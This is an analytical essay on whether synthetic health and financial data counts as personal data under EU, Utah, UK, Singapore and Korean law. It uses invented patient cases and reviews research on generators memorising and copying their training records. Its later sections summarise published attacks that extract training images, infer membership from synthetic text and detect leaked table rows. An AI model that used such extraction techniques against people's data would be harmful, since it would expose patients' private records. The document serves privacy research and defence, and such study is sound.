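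In Example 20 of the draft, someone uses a dataset on all the employees of a big organisation to infer their salaries. The method gets one salary right, but nobody could tell which one except by guessing, so the EDPB concludes that it does not violate No Inference. If the attacker had known which salary was right, that one inference would have been a violation. The number of correct guesses therefore matters less than whether an attacker can pick them out. An attack that makes three claims and gets them all right is legally worse than one that makes 10,000 and gets 300 right with no sign of which ones.

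### Four invented cases

Suppose a synthetic table includes a woman born in 1961 who lives in Graz, has diabetes and had a hip replacement in 2023. A real woman in Graz fits that description but has never been a patient at the hospital that made the table. A neighbour who reads the row might be convinced that it is about her. But her record was never in the source data, so any conclusion about her does not rely on information about her, and the table is anonymous with respect to her. If an insurer took the row to be hers and raised her premium, the insurer's own note about her would be personal data, and she could demand a correction.

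A match can be a coincidence even if the woman was a patient. If 40 patients share those details, the generator would be just as likely to produce the row without her. The neighbour can't tell such a match from a copy of her record, but the hospital can test which it is.

The result is different if the generator reproduces an outlier's record without the name. Suppose the hospital has one patient with Fabry disease, a man in his fifties who also had a kidney transplant and was treated for depression, and a synthetic row contains all of these details. His colleagues know about the disease and the transplant, perhaps from a local newspaper story about a fundraiser for him, and learn about the depression from the row. The combination is unique and relates to him, the newspaper story links it to his name, and the row would almost certainly not exist without his record, so the table fails all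 three criteria.

The vendor's best reply is that nobody can be sure the row is real, because the generator also invents patients. That argument is somewhat persuasive if the table contains a dozen Fabry patients with differing histories, but weak if all the Fabry rows agree, as they do in the six-patient clinic. The hospital could also restrict access. If the table goes only to a secure laboratory abroad whose staff have no realistic way of identifying the patients, it might be anonymous for them under the contextual approach. Once the hospital publishes the table, the man's colleagues can read it, and his one record makes the entire table personal data.

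In the third case, a bank trains a generator on its loan history and gives the synthetic table to a lender. The lender finds that 30% of borrowers with a certain pattern of overdrafts failed to repay. It refuses a loan to Marta, who has that pattern but was never a customer of the bank. The lender's assessment of Marta is personal data, and she has rights over it. But the table remains anonymous, because the lender's conclusion relies on a general pattern. The EDPB gives almost the same example, but with anonymised records of real loans.

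The answer would hardly change if Marta had been a customer of the bank and had failed to repay. If 3,600 of 12,000 borrowers with the pattern defaulted, the default rate is 30% with her record and 29.99% without it, a difference too small to change any lender's decision. She is refused the loan either way, so the identifiability test does not protect her from being judged by what other people did. That protection has to come from other rules, such as those on automated decisions and discrimination.

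A synthetic table built from a rare-disease register is the hardest of the four. Suppose an Austrian register lists 60 people with an inherited disease and records their birth year, sex, state, mutation, age at first symptoms and treatment. Everyone in the register has the disease, so anyone who can show that a person was in it learns that person's diagnosis. The EDPB gives a milder example, in which an attacker works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex belongs to a rowing club.

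Each patient's influence is easier to see in a small register. If only one patient lives in Tyrol, a generator trained without her would produce no rows from Tyrol, unless it adds noise or merges regions. A row from Tyrol therefore reveals that the register includes someone there. General findings, such as the usual age at which symptoms begin, may still pass the test, since removing one patient of 60 normally changes them little. LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) notes that detailed clinical and genomic profiles are especially likely to be unique, and that an attacker may be able to match them with other registries, public genetic databases or data from wearable devices.

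Families complicate the comparison between versions. Suppose a brother and sister in the register share a very rare mutation. If the hospital removes only the brother's row, the generator still learns the mutation from his sister's, so the inference about him seems not to depend on his data. But the EDPB's test removes all data *relating* to the person, and a sister's genetic results arguably relate to her brother. If so, the hospital should remove both rows. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, raises a related problem with the contextual approach. Even if a hospital is sure that no relative will ever receive the dataset, somebody else could use a relative's genetic information to identify a person in it.

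The contextual approach can help less with a rare-disease register than with an ordinary hospital table. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute can treat a table as safe from linkage partly because no one likely to see it knows which patients are in it. But researchers on a rare disease are often the doctors who treat the patients, and the patients often know one another. The register could release broad regions instead of states, leave out the mutation, or keep the table in a secure environment for researchers with no connection to the patients. A detailed table for public download would be very hard to defend as anonymous.

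## Is synthetic data personal data? What regulators, legislators and scholars say

Testing a synthetic table patient by patient is slow, and only someone with the source records can do it properly. Hospitals and vendors would rather have a rule that decides in advance whether synthetic data is personal data, and Utah's legislature has written something like one. Data protection authorities in Europe and Asia instead ask for evidence about the particular dataset. Some legal scholars think this dispute partly misses the problem, because synthetic records can harm people who can't be identified from them.

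### Utah's exemption

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), a bill mostly about disclosing chatbot use and setting up a state office for AI policy, added one line to the state's consumer privacy law: "'Deidentified data' includes synthetic data." That law does not count de-identified data as personal data, so a company that holds only synthetic records need not answer customers who ask to see or delete them. The law exempts hospitals and others bound by HIPAA, so the added line matters to companies HIPAA doesn't cover, such as the maker of a fitness app.

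How much the exemption covers depends on what counts as synthetic. Under Utah Code's *13-61-101 Definitions*, data counts as synthetic if an algorithm or a statistical model produced it and if it includes no personal data. The second condition makes the exemption look circular.

Suppose the app's maker trains a generator on its users' records, and one synthetic row resembles a real user so closely that her colleagues would recognise her. Under the definitions, the row isn't personal data if it is de-identified, and it is de-identified if it is synthetic. But it is synthetic only if it contains no personal data, which is what the company is trying to find out. The text is therefore consistent with either answer. If the company assumes that the row is not personal, the row qualifies as synthetic, and so as de-identified and not personal. If the company assumes that the row is personal, it doesn't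 qualify as synthetic, and it also fails the ordinary definition of de-identified data because people can link it to the user, so it is personal.

A court would probably avoid this circularity by starting from the main clause of the definition of personal data, which covers information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identified or identifiable person. Her colleagues can link the row to her, so it is personal and therefore not synthetic in Utah's sense, whatever the vendor calls it. Pilgram, Ko and colleagues (2025) read the law the same way in *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data*. On that reading, Utah's test is nearly the same as the GDPR's, though more lenient, since Utah's code treats a person as identifiable only if somebody can "readily" identify them.

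The effect of the added line is therefore unclear. A holder of ordinary de-identified data must take reasonable measures against re-identification, promise publicly not to attempt it, and bind recipients by contract to do the same. The legislature may have meant to exempt holders of synthetic data from these duties. Or "includes" may only introduce an example, in which case the duties still apply and the line changes nothing. Under the first reading, the app's maker could pass its table to a data broker without any contract against re-identification. That would be harmless if the table were safe, but the contract exists for cases where the maker is wrong about that. Companies should also check the wording, because an amended version replaces the current definitions on 1 January 2027.

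The idea behind such an exemption is that generating synthetic data destroys the link to real people. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, as quoted by Ganev and De Cristofaro, argued that synthesis makes an attack "virtually impossible" because it reduces the data to a limited set of parameters and the original observations "are simply no longer there". The six-patient clinic is a counterexample, because its generator also kept only parameters, but the ones for Fabry disease were patient 6's own values.

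The European Union's AI Act comes close to the same assumption when it lists synthetic data beside anonymised data. *Synthetic Data and Health Privacy* (2025) welcomes the recognition but objects that the Act sets no privacy standard that synthetic data must meet to count as non-personal. The US Food and Drug Administration's glossary defines synthetic data by how it is made, which is a sensible way to distinguish artificial records from collected ones. But as *Synthetic data in medicine* points out, duties under the GDPR depend on whether the data can identify someone.

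Exempting synthetic data as a category would have the advantage of certainty. A start-up that buys a synthetic table cannot compare it with the source records, so it would benefit from a rule that made the comparison unnecessary. But the rule would also exempt real records that someone had run through an algorithm and relabelled as synthetic. A program that adds ten years to every patient's age literally generates new data. Only Utah's requirement that the result contain no personal data excludes such a table, and checking that requirement means testing the table.

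### Personal until somebody shows otherwise

European regulators mostly start from the opposite presumption. The fullest account of their approach is *Are synthetic health data 'personal data'?* (Mitchell and Redrup Hill, 2023), a report by the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank linked to the University of Cambridge. Britain's medicines regulator, which makes synthetic versions of patient records, commissioned the report to find out which law applied to them. Mitchell and Redrup Hill found no court judgment on the question anywhere, and Pilgram and colleagues still knew of none in late 2025.

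Regulators take what Mitchell and Redrup Hill call an "orthodox" approach, treating synthetic data as one more way of protecting privacy, like older methods of anonymisation. If the source records are personal data, the regulator presumes that the generator and its output are too, until the controller can show with confidence that it has anonymised them. To show this, the hospital has to consider the data, the possible attacks and the safeguards around the table. It should measure the risk statistically where it can and have somebody attempt the attacks. If the remaining risk is remote, the hospital may treat the table as anonymous, but it has to reassess the risk when new attacks or new public datasets appear.

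In 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor advised a privacy assessment "to ensure that the resulting synthetic data is not actual personal data". The assessment would cover how far people can be identified in the data and how much new information about them this would reveal. Alexis Léautier, an engineer at the French regulator, CNIL, wrote in 2022 that synthetic data carries some risk, but less than using real records. Freshfields' *Synthetic data a privacy panacea* names the Spanish authority among those examining the same risk, and advises companies that a synthetic record is probably personal data if it relates to an identifiable person.

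One Norwegian decision seems to go further. The regulator fined the country's sports confederation €125,000 after an error while testing a cloud system exposed the details of 3.2 million people online for 87 days. It found that the confederation could have used synthetic data for the test. Mitchell and Redrup Hill take this to imply that suitable synthetic data would not have disclosed anyone's personal data. That is probably right for this case, but a software test needs only plausible names and addresses, which a programmer can invent. The decision is therefore weak support for the view that the output of a generator trained on patient files discloses no personal data.

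The ICO, the British regulator, says that whether synthetic data is anonymous depends on whether somebody can infer the source records' personal information from it. It is most concerned about outliers, and suggests deleting them before training or using differential privacy. It also accepts that a hospital may add less noise to a table that researchers can use only inside a secure facility than to one that anyone could download.

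The ICO concedes that sometimes no setting will work. A bank that wants synthetic transactions to catch fraud needs the outliers, since fraudulent transactions are unusual by nature, and a table without them is useless for that purpose. The bank would have to handle a table that includes them as personal data or find another method. The ICO has been reviewing this guidance since Parliament changed the law in June 2025.

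The orthodox approach is cautious, and Mitchell and Redrup Hill list its drawbacks. Developers may add so much noise, or restrict access so tightly, that the data are of little use to researchers. Small developers may lack the time and expertise for a full audit, and those who can afford one may pass the cost on.

If a synthetic table is personal data, it is also unclear how the usual rights would work. Suppose the man with Fabry disease recognises himself in a row that lists a drug he never took, and demands a correction under Article 16. The hospital can reply that the row describes an artificial patient and was never meant to be accurate about him. If he instead objects to the use of his data, the hospital would have to retrain the generator without him and issue a new table, and it is unclear how it would recall copies of the old one that people had already downloaded.

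For these reasons, Mitchell and Redrup Hill suggest that regulators consider letting controllers start by presuming that synthetic data is non-personal when the method used to generate it leaves almost no risk of identification. Controllers would still have to assess that risk themselves. Mitchell and Redrup Hill also doubt that data protection law should cover synthetic rows that happen to match someone who was never in the source records.

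The choice of presumption may decide most disputes. If a hospital runs several attacks on its table and none succeeds, the table may be safe or the attacks may have been poor. The orthodox approach requires the hospital to show that its tests were good enough, while the alternative would require a patient or regulator to find a leak, and patients have neither the source records nor the generator. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) firmly supports the orthodox approach, and would call synthetic data anonymised only when tests confirm that the generator does not reproduce information about identifiable people. But *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* finds no robust and objective method of establishing this, and concludes that the legal status of such data remains ambiguous under both the GDPR and HIPAA. If that is right,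 tests will normally be inconclusive and the burden of proof will usually decide the outcome.

### The British, Singaporean and Korean guides

By late 2025 only three privacy regulators had published formal guidance on synthetic data: the ICO in 2023, and the Singaporean and South Korean regulators in 2024. Pilgram and colleagues, one of whom works for the Singapore regulator, compared the three sets of guidance.

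| | United Kingdom | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an organisation train a generator without fresh consent? | Yes, on another lawful ground such as legitimate interests | Yes, under exceptions such as legitimate interests or research | Yes, though health research may need an ethics board's review |
| How strongly does the regulator call for a privacy test? | As a requirement | As good practice | As a recommendation |
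| What does the test look for? | Whether personal information can be inferred from the output | Disclosure of attributes and of membership in the source data | Singling out, linkability and inference |
| Is there a numerical limit? | No | For identity disclosure, borrowed from guidelines on anonymised data | A preferred limit for one measure of linkability, and a way to derive others from a baseline |

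None of the three regulators accepts that records are safe merely because they are synthetic. Singapore's regulator warns that information about a person in the source data "can still be leaked", according to slides by the Electronic Health Information Laboratory at CHEO, a Canadian children's hospital. South Korea's guide treats fully synthetic data as "anonymous or pseudonymous" depending on how safe it proves. Pseudonymised data is normally still personal, so a Korean hospital could follow the whole procedure and still have to protect the resulting table much like coded patient files.

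The Korean regulator gives the most practical advice. It suggests that a panel of at least three experts decide whether the organisation generated the data properly and whether the result counts as non-personal. This resembles HIPAA's Expert Determination, which requires only one expert. The regulator has also published five synthetic datasets as references, including one of blood sugar readings with the patient's age and the time since the last meal. Singapore's regulator puts more weight on reducing risk at each stage, by using fewer columns, making values less precise and removing outliers, then managing the remaining risk with contracts and technical controls.

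Singapore's numerical limit comes from standards for real records with the names removed, which measure how likely somebody is to match a row to the person it describes. A synthetic row usually describes nobody, so a table can easily meet the limit and still allow an inference about an unusual patient. The Singapore regulator cautions that the two kinds of data need different estimates of risk. In Canada, *An assessment of synthetic data generation, use and disclosure* questions whether "identifiability" in the federal privacy statute can extend to such inferences, as newer rules in Europe and Quebec suggest it should.

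Critics writing in *The Lancet* in 2022 called synthetic patient data a "widening legal loophole" through which insurers and technology companies could reuse health information without limits. Pilgram and colleagues answer that regulators plainly expect organisations to assess the privacy risk, and that synthetic data falls outside the law only if that risk is very low. They are right about the regulators' position, so the loophole is narrower in law than the critics suggest. It may still be wide in practice, because the regulators' guides are not binding like a statute, leave most of the limits open, and depend on organisations to run the tests themselves. A company that skips the tests may well escape notice, since outsiders cannot tell from the synthetic data alone whether it reveals personal information.

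### Harm to people nobody can identify

All of this assumes that the law should care about synthetic data when it identifies someone. Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey challenged that assumption in a 2024 *Iowa Law Review* article, one of the first long legal studies of the subject. They argue that lawmakers designed current law for data collected from the world, and that synthetic data will unsettle the law on privacy, competition between firms, and data quality. On privacy, Ganev and De Cristofaro report that Gal and Lynskey doubt the claim that synthetic data isn't personal. They also ask how the law should treat data that links to nobody in the source records, and the inferences drawn from it.

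Inferences from synthetic data matter because they can affect decisions about people. A lender turned Marta down because of a pattern in a bank's synthetic table. The GDPR gives her rights over the lender's file on her, but she cannot challenge the pattern in the bank's table.

In *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) largely agree with Gal and Lynskey but think their analysis focuses too much on how far synthetic data derives from collected data. They think the makers' assumptions about the world, which they call ground-truth assumptions, matter just as much. They distinguish three kinds of synthetic data. Transformed data is a collected dataset altered to hide details while keeping chosen statistics. Augmented data is a dataset with records added to bring it closer to reality. Simulated data, such as the residents invented by Synthea, comes almost entirely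 from background knowledge.

Cofone and colleagues' main example is the hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned. The company trained it on past applicants' CVs, most of them from men, and the algorithm learned to mark down CVs that mentioned women's activities. If Amazon had filled the gap with synthetic CVs from successful women, somebody would have had to decide what such a CV looks like, with few real ones to go by. A wrong guess would have kept later applicants from getting a job without revealing anything about anyone. Transformed data can fail by revealing who people are. Netflix released film ratings with the names removed in 2006, but subscribers could still be identified. Cofone and colleagues suggest that the company should have given up some accuracy for better privacy.

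On this view, a simulated dataset can be dangerous even if it is perfectly private. None of Synthea's patients had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, so a hospital that used them to plan its wards would have too few beds.

In 2024, Ana Beduschi, a law professor at the University of Exeter, called for clear guidelines that cover all synthetic data, whether or not it is personal, and that prioritize transparency, accountability and fairness. Her concerns included the misleading material that generative AI can spread, which a test of identifiability would not catch.

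The usual objection is that data protection law would then cover almost everything. Mitchell and Redrup Hill mention the wider debate over whether the idea of personal data is already overstretched. The GDPR relies mainly on rights that individuals exercise over information about themselves, and these are poorly suited to harms that fall on a neighbourhood or on everyone with a certain spending pattern. Some scholars would therefore keep the definition of personal data narrow and regulate harmful uses of algorithms separately. The PHG Foundation makes a similar suggestion in *Synthetic health data, real regulatory challenge*, and adds that new rules would reduce the temptation to stretch the old ones.

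Pilgram and colleagues also object that harmful patterns about groups can come from any useful dataset, so they are a poor reason for special rules on synthetic data. They add that organisations would have less reason to anonymise anything if lawmakers brought anonymised data back within privacy law. To illustrate the problem that remains, they cite an Ontario company that supplied software for medical records and sold de-identified patient data. The province's privacy commissioner found no evidence that the company had anonymised the data badly, but criticised its lack of openness with patients.

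Regulators can already do a little about such cases without changing the definition. The ICO advises organisations to use anonymous information only in ways that people would reasonably expect, and to be able to justify any adverse effect when they use it to make decisions about people. This advice is not a statutory duty, but Pilgram and colleagues note that the ICO draws on it when interpreting the legal principle of fairness. Under it, at least the bank that made the loan table might have been expected to explain its actions.

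The scholars' criticism supplements the identifiability test. It gives good reasons for regulating how lenders and employers use synthetic data, but whether a hospital may publish a synthetic table still depends on whether the table identifies a patient.

### The generator as an object in its own right

A hospital that shares its generator, or lets outsiders query it, also has to classify the generator itself as personal data or anonymous. The EDPB considered AI models in general in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It concluded that storing parameters instead of records does not by itself make a model anonymous, and told national regulators to decide case by case.

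Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. This assessment takes into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to give out information about the people whose data it was trained on, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot qualify as anonymous.

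The clinic's naive Bayes generator fails on both counts, because anyone who can read its parameters or query it for Fabry patients can get patient 6's record. A neural generator's parameters are harder to interpret, but the hospital would still have to show that nobody could extract his record.

To show this, the hospital needs documents as well as tests. The opinion refers to how the developer selected and reduced the training data, trained the model and limited its outputs, and how well the model resisted known attacks. If the documents do not establish that the model is anonymous, a regulator may conclude that the developer has breached its duty under Article 5 to be able to demonstrate compliance. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer here too. Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, whose article on the opinion is summarised on Private Law Theory, finds that national regulators also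 stress this burden when they assess anonymisation.

The opinion also covers the case where a model's developer had no right to use the training data. If the developer then makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. A start-up could therefore lawfully use an anonymous generator even if the hospital that trained it had no lawful ground, although the hospital would remain liable for the training. If the generator is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to the start-up's use, and regulators will consider whether the start-up properly checked how the hospital obtained and used the records, even though the start-up never saw them.

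Ganev and De Cristofaro go further and argue that a claim of anonymity should be judged mainly for the generator, even when customers only ask for tables. The generator processed the personal data, and nobody knows how much of it the generator has retained. Testing one table shows only what came out that time. The clinic could publish six rows that happen to omit patient 6, and the table would pass every check even though the generator still held his record and could reproduce it for the next customer.

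To make this testable, they match each of the three risks in the older European guidance with a type of attack. To test for singling out, an attacker looks for output that changes noticeably when one person's record is added to the training data. For linkability, the attacker tries to work out whether a given person was in the source records, and for inference, the attacker tries to learn an unknown fact about that person. If an attacker can rebuild whole records, the generator fails on all three. They would run these attacks under the ICO's "motivated intruder" test, which assumes a competent person with suitable resources who wants to identify someone.

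The proposal fills a gap left by the EDPB, which asks for resistance to such attacks in its opinion without explaining which legal risk each one measures or how much access the attacker should have. But Ganev and De Cristofaro admit that the attacks correspond only loosely to the legal risks. Finding out that somebody was in the source data is different from linking two records about them, and a generator that resists all the attacks might still produce a row with a combination of values that only one person has. The proposal also doesn't specify how successful an attack must be to prove that the data is personal.

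A harder objection is that the law looks at what a particular recipient could do. In *EDPS v SRB* the Court of Justice accepted that coded data might be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. If the hospital generates a single table, deletes the generator and gives the table to one laboratory, the laboratory can't query the generator, so judging the table as if it could would exaggerate the risk. Ganev and De Cristofaro can reply that an attacker who knows which algorithm the hospital used can train copies on similar data and learn what traces a person leaves. That reply is fair for a table on a public website but seems far-fetched for one that stays in a locked laboratory. The sensible course is to judge the generator wherever anyone outside the hospital can use it or is likely to obtain it, and otherwise to judge the table together with the method that produced it.

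### Two readings of the evidence

Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that neither a generator nor its output should count as anonymous without an added defence such as differential privacy, because published attacks have already demonstrated all three risks. Vallevik, Befring and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Processing of synthetic data in AI development for healthcare*, finding that synthetic data is "likely anonymous, depending on certain factors". They analysed the EU's legal sources and ran an experiment in which they generated synthetic data and simulated inference attacks on it. They also argued that people commonly misjudge the technical risk of identification.

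The two teams disagree more about which attacks the law should consider than about whether attacks can work. Ganev and De Cristofaro give weight to what a skilled intruder could do with access to a generator. Vallevik and colleagues ask whether the risk in synthetic data reaches the GDPR's threshold, and stress how uncertain the meaning of "reasonably likely" is. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation partly support each view. Under them, controllers should ignore far-fetched means, which favours the more relaxed conclusion, but one exposed patient is enough to make a table personal data, which favours the stricter one.

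The result of such an experiment also may not hold for another hospital's table, because the risk depends on the generator and on how unusual the patients are. A finding of "likely anonymous" for one dataset is weak evidence that synthetic data would protect the 60 people in a rare-disease register. Vallevik and colleagues want regulators to state clearly how much risk is acceptable, so that hospitals can share data for medical AI without guessing.

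## Copied and memorised records in synthetic output

Synthetic data fails the identifiability test most plainly when a generator outputs one of its source records, because an attacker can read the record without having to infer anything. The clinic's naive Bayes generator copied patient 6's record, but it had only six source records, and vendors sell neural generators trained on thousands. Researchers who searched the output of such generators found many copies in medical images and tables, but hardly any in text.

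### Why generators memorise

Training pushes a generator towards records that resemble its source records, and an exact copy resembles them most closely. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies an existing proof about diffusion models to one that generates tables. If the network learned to remove noise perfectly, every record it generated would be a copy of a source record, at least in the compressed form in which the model works. Real networks produce new records partly because limited capacity or too little training prevents them from learning to do this perfectly.

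Memorisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on anything else. Developers watch for overfitting by testing the model on records they held back, and they stop training when its score on those records gets worse. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) warn in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* that this check can miss memorisation, which may increase while the score is still improving.

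A network is more likely to memorise a record the more often it sees it in training. In one experiment on brain scans, the network saw every scan 2,000 times. Small datasets are risky because developers often train for a fixed number of steps, so having fewer records means repeating each one more often. Duplicates have the same effect. In hospital data they need not be clerical errors, since a patient who comes in every month for the same treatment has a dozen nearly identical records a year. Larger networks also tend to memorise more because they have more room to store individual records.

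Outliers such as the clinic's Fabry patient are a separate problem because the generator has no similar records to learn from. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that a generator may need to memorise outliers to be accurate enough for its purpose, so the developer can't always solve this by making the generator cruder.

### Copies, near copies and coincidences

An exact copy in a table is a row that matches a source row in every column. Images and measurements need a looser definition, because a copied scan may come out slightly blurred or rotated. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, call two brain scans exact duplicates if every anatomical structure in one has an identical counterpart in the other, ignoring flaws such as uniform blur. In a near-duplicate, some structures have changed shape but the brain is still recognisably the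 same one, so near copies can also identify a patient.

A generated record can also resemble a real one by coincidence. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) compared generated pictures with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Nearly all the pairs that passed a strict similarity limit showed plain blue skies or green landscapes. Such pictures look much alike, so a match did not mean that the generator had stored a particular photograph. The researchers therefore counted a generated picture as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training photograph compared with the next nearest ones.

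Fang and colleagues use a similar rule for tables. They count a synthetic row as memorised if its distance to the nearest source row is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Some new rows meet this rule by chance. In a table with one numeric column of randomly scattered values, about a third of new values would meet it, because a random value often falls much closer to one neighbour than to the next. Each further independent column divides that share by about three, so with five such columns only about one new row in 240 would meet the rule.

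The case of the woman in Graz showed that a chance match is not a leak. Developers can estimate how common such matches are by counting how many real records that the generator never saw also seem to have copies in the output. Those matches must be coincidences, and a similar share of source records probably match by chance too. This test takes less computation than retraining the generator without each person.

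### Photographs and medical scans

Nasr and colleagues drew attention to the problem with an experiment on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on 160 million captioned pictures from the web. They took the captions of the 350,000 pictures with the most duplicates and generated 500 images from each caption. A generator normally gives a different image every time, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 images were nearly the same. They found 109 near copies of training pictures among the 175 million generated images, and more than half of the copies were photographs of a recognisable person.

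That is a tiny yield, but the method identified 50 of the copies with no false alarms and without consulting the source pictures. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the ability to identify copies this way matters more than the yield. However, the attack requires access to the generator and knowledge of some captions, so someone with only a published set of images could not repeat it.

Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 duplicates in the training data, partly because the researchers looked mainly at heavily duplicated pictures. When they tested unusual pictures that appeared only once, Google's Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Imagen was a bigger network that had trained for longer on fewer pictures.

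Hospitals have far fewer images than the web, and Dar and colleagues tested whether diffusion models copy their training images at that scale. They trained models on four sets of scans, two on each three-dimensional set and one on the X-rays, and generated as many new scans as there were source scans. A pixel-by-pixel comparison misses a copy that is flipped or slightly turned, so they trained a separate network to recognise a scan and its altered versions as the same.

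| Scans | Number used for training | Source scans with a copy in the output | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary arteries (CT) | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee (MRI) | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain (MRI) | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| Chest (X-ray) | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

On average, the models copied 37.2% of the source scans, and 68.7% of the scans they generated were copies. A hospital that published this output as synthetic data would mostly be publishing copies of its patients' scans.

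Coincidence explains only a small part of this. The same detector flagged 2.2% of brain scans and 5.9% of X-rays that were not in the models' training data. Two experts compared 50 of the detected X-ray copies with their originals. Each rejected six and judged most of the rest to be near copies, with differences such as a missing small blood vessel. So the true rates are somewhat lower than those in the table, and exact copies are a minority, at least for X-rays.

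Other kinds of generator copied less in some of the tests, but they also made worse images. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, a diffusion model reproduced about twice as many source pictures as a GAN of the same quality, though the GAN still reproduced 150. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) reports that diffusion models also copied more than GANs when generating brain scans and chest X-rays.

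Training on more data lowers each patient's risk but may not reduce the number of patients exposed. When Dar and colleagues increased the X-ray training set from 5,000 to 20,000 scans, showing the network each scan as often in both cases, the share of scans copied fell from about 54% to 18%, but the number copied rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Some of that rise is probably false alarms, which become more common as the output grows. The number matters more than the share because one exposed patient is enough under the EDPB's draft.

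### Text

Language models can recite passages from their training data when someone prompts them to. With synthetic text, however, the developer chooses the prompts and the recipient sees only the results. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied this case by fine-tuning a language model on film reviews and on news articles, then having it write the same number of new ones. They planted test passages, called canaries, in the training data so they could look for traces of them in the output.

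The synthetic text contained almost nothing copied from the canaries, which are records planted in the training data to test for leakage. In one test, each canary was 50 words long and appeared 16 times in the training data. On average, 4.9 of its four-word sequences turned up somewhere in the synthetic reviews, compared with 4.1 when the model had not been trained on the canary. Eight-word sequences hardly ever appeared in either case.

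But the synthetic text still revealed something about its training data. The researchers counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in it and used the counts to infer which canaries had been in that data. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored up to 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news. An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model itself scored between 0.91 and 0.999.

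These results are fairly reassuring about copying, but they come from reviews and news articles rather than hospital notes. A discharge letter can identify a patient in a few words, such as a rare diagnosis and the name of a village, and a search for long copied passages would miss those words.

### Tables

Fang and colleagues trained two diffusion models on four public datasets and applied the one-third rule to the output. The two models produced similar shares of near copies. About 20% of the synthetic rows were near copies for a dataset on credit card defaults, and up to 80% for one of telescope readings. Longer training raised the share until it levelled off, and cutting the training data to 0.1% of its original size raised it in every dataset. By the arithmetic above, chance could account for some of the 20% if the columns are strongly related, but hardly for the 80%.

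Language models generate a row as text, one piece at a time, so they can copy a long number from a source row and generate new values for the rest. Suppose a bank customer has a balance of 48,213.67, and a synthetic row shows exactly that balance with a different age and postcode. A column-by-column comparison would show few similarities between the two rows, even though hardly any other customer has that balance.

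Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Tables Leak*, built an attack that exploits this memorisation. They write each real row as a string of characters and count the fewest single-character changes that would turn it into a synthetic row. An unusually small count suggests that the generator had been given the real row. The attacker needs only the synthetic table and the real row being tested.

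The researchers first tested the attack on a common shortcut, where a developer pastes a few dozen real rows into a prompt and asks for more like them. They used 35 public datasets and three models from 2024 and 2025. On average the attack did only a little better than guessing, with scores from 0.54 to 0.63. But in the 20 worst runs for Meta's Llama 3.3, the attack flagged 64% of the pasted rows with no false alarms. For TabPFN, a model built for tables, the figure was 57%, and in several runs the attack identified every row.

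Picking the worst runs exaggerates the typical risk, but a hospital can't know in advance whether its table will produce one. Prompts with fewer examples leaked more. Ward and colleagues also conclude that larger models leak more, but their results support this only weakly, because TabPFN is small and leaked more than GPT-4o-mini.

Fine-tuned language models leaked less, with scores between 0.50 and 0.70, and the attack found no leakage in two older generators that don't write rows as text. Leakage increased with the number of digits in each row, up to about 100. Generating more rows also increased leakage, which matters for products that let customers generate as many tables as they like. Scores were up to 0.2 higher when there were ten times as many synthetic rows as source rows than when the numbers were equal.

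### Who is most exposed

People whose records are repeated or unusual run the highest risk. The risk seems to depend partly on the record itself, whichever model generates the data. Nasr and colleagues found that a diffusion model and a GAN had memorised 244 of the same pictures, when about ten would be expected by chance.

A generator may also leave out unusual patients. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, planted artificial marks in medical images and trained diffusion models on them. Some models reproduced the marks exactly, which would expose a real patient. Others ignored them, which would exclude similar patients from research on the synthetic data. Meeus and colleagues saw something similar in text. The model memorised stranger canaries (planted text) more strongly, but very strange ones left almost no trace in the synthetic reviews because ordinary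 prompts never led the model to produce them. An attacker who could query the model could still detect these canaries.

The average privacy risk can be low even when a generator has copied or memorised some records. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* describes a 2026 study in *Nature* led by Moritz Knolle, a doctoral student in Munich, who attacked medical AI models trained on seven kinds of patient data and measured the risk to each patient separately. According to Imperial College London, whose researchers took part, standard evaluations can miss serious risks to individuals, particularly those from underrepresented groups. The study covers medical AI models in general, so it supports the point about generators only by analogy.

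### Removing names before training

Hospitals usually remove names before training a model, so any record the model copies has no name on it. If the source records already met HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, a copied row would normally reveal nothing that an American hospital could not have released anyway. Removing names gives much less legal assurance under the GDPR, whose broader test may still count the copied row as personal data.

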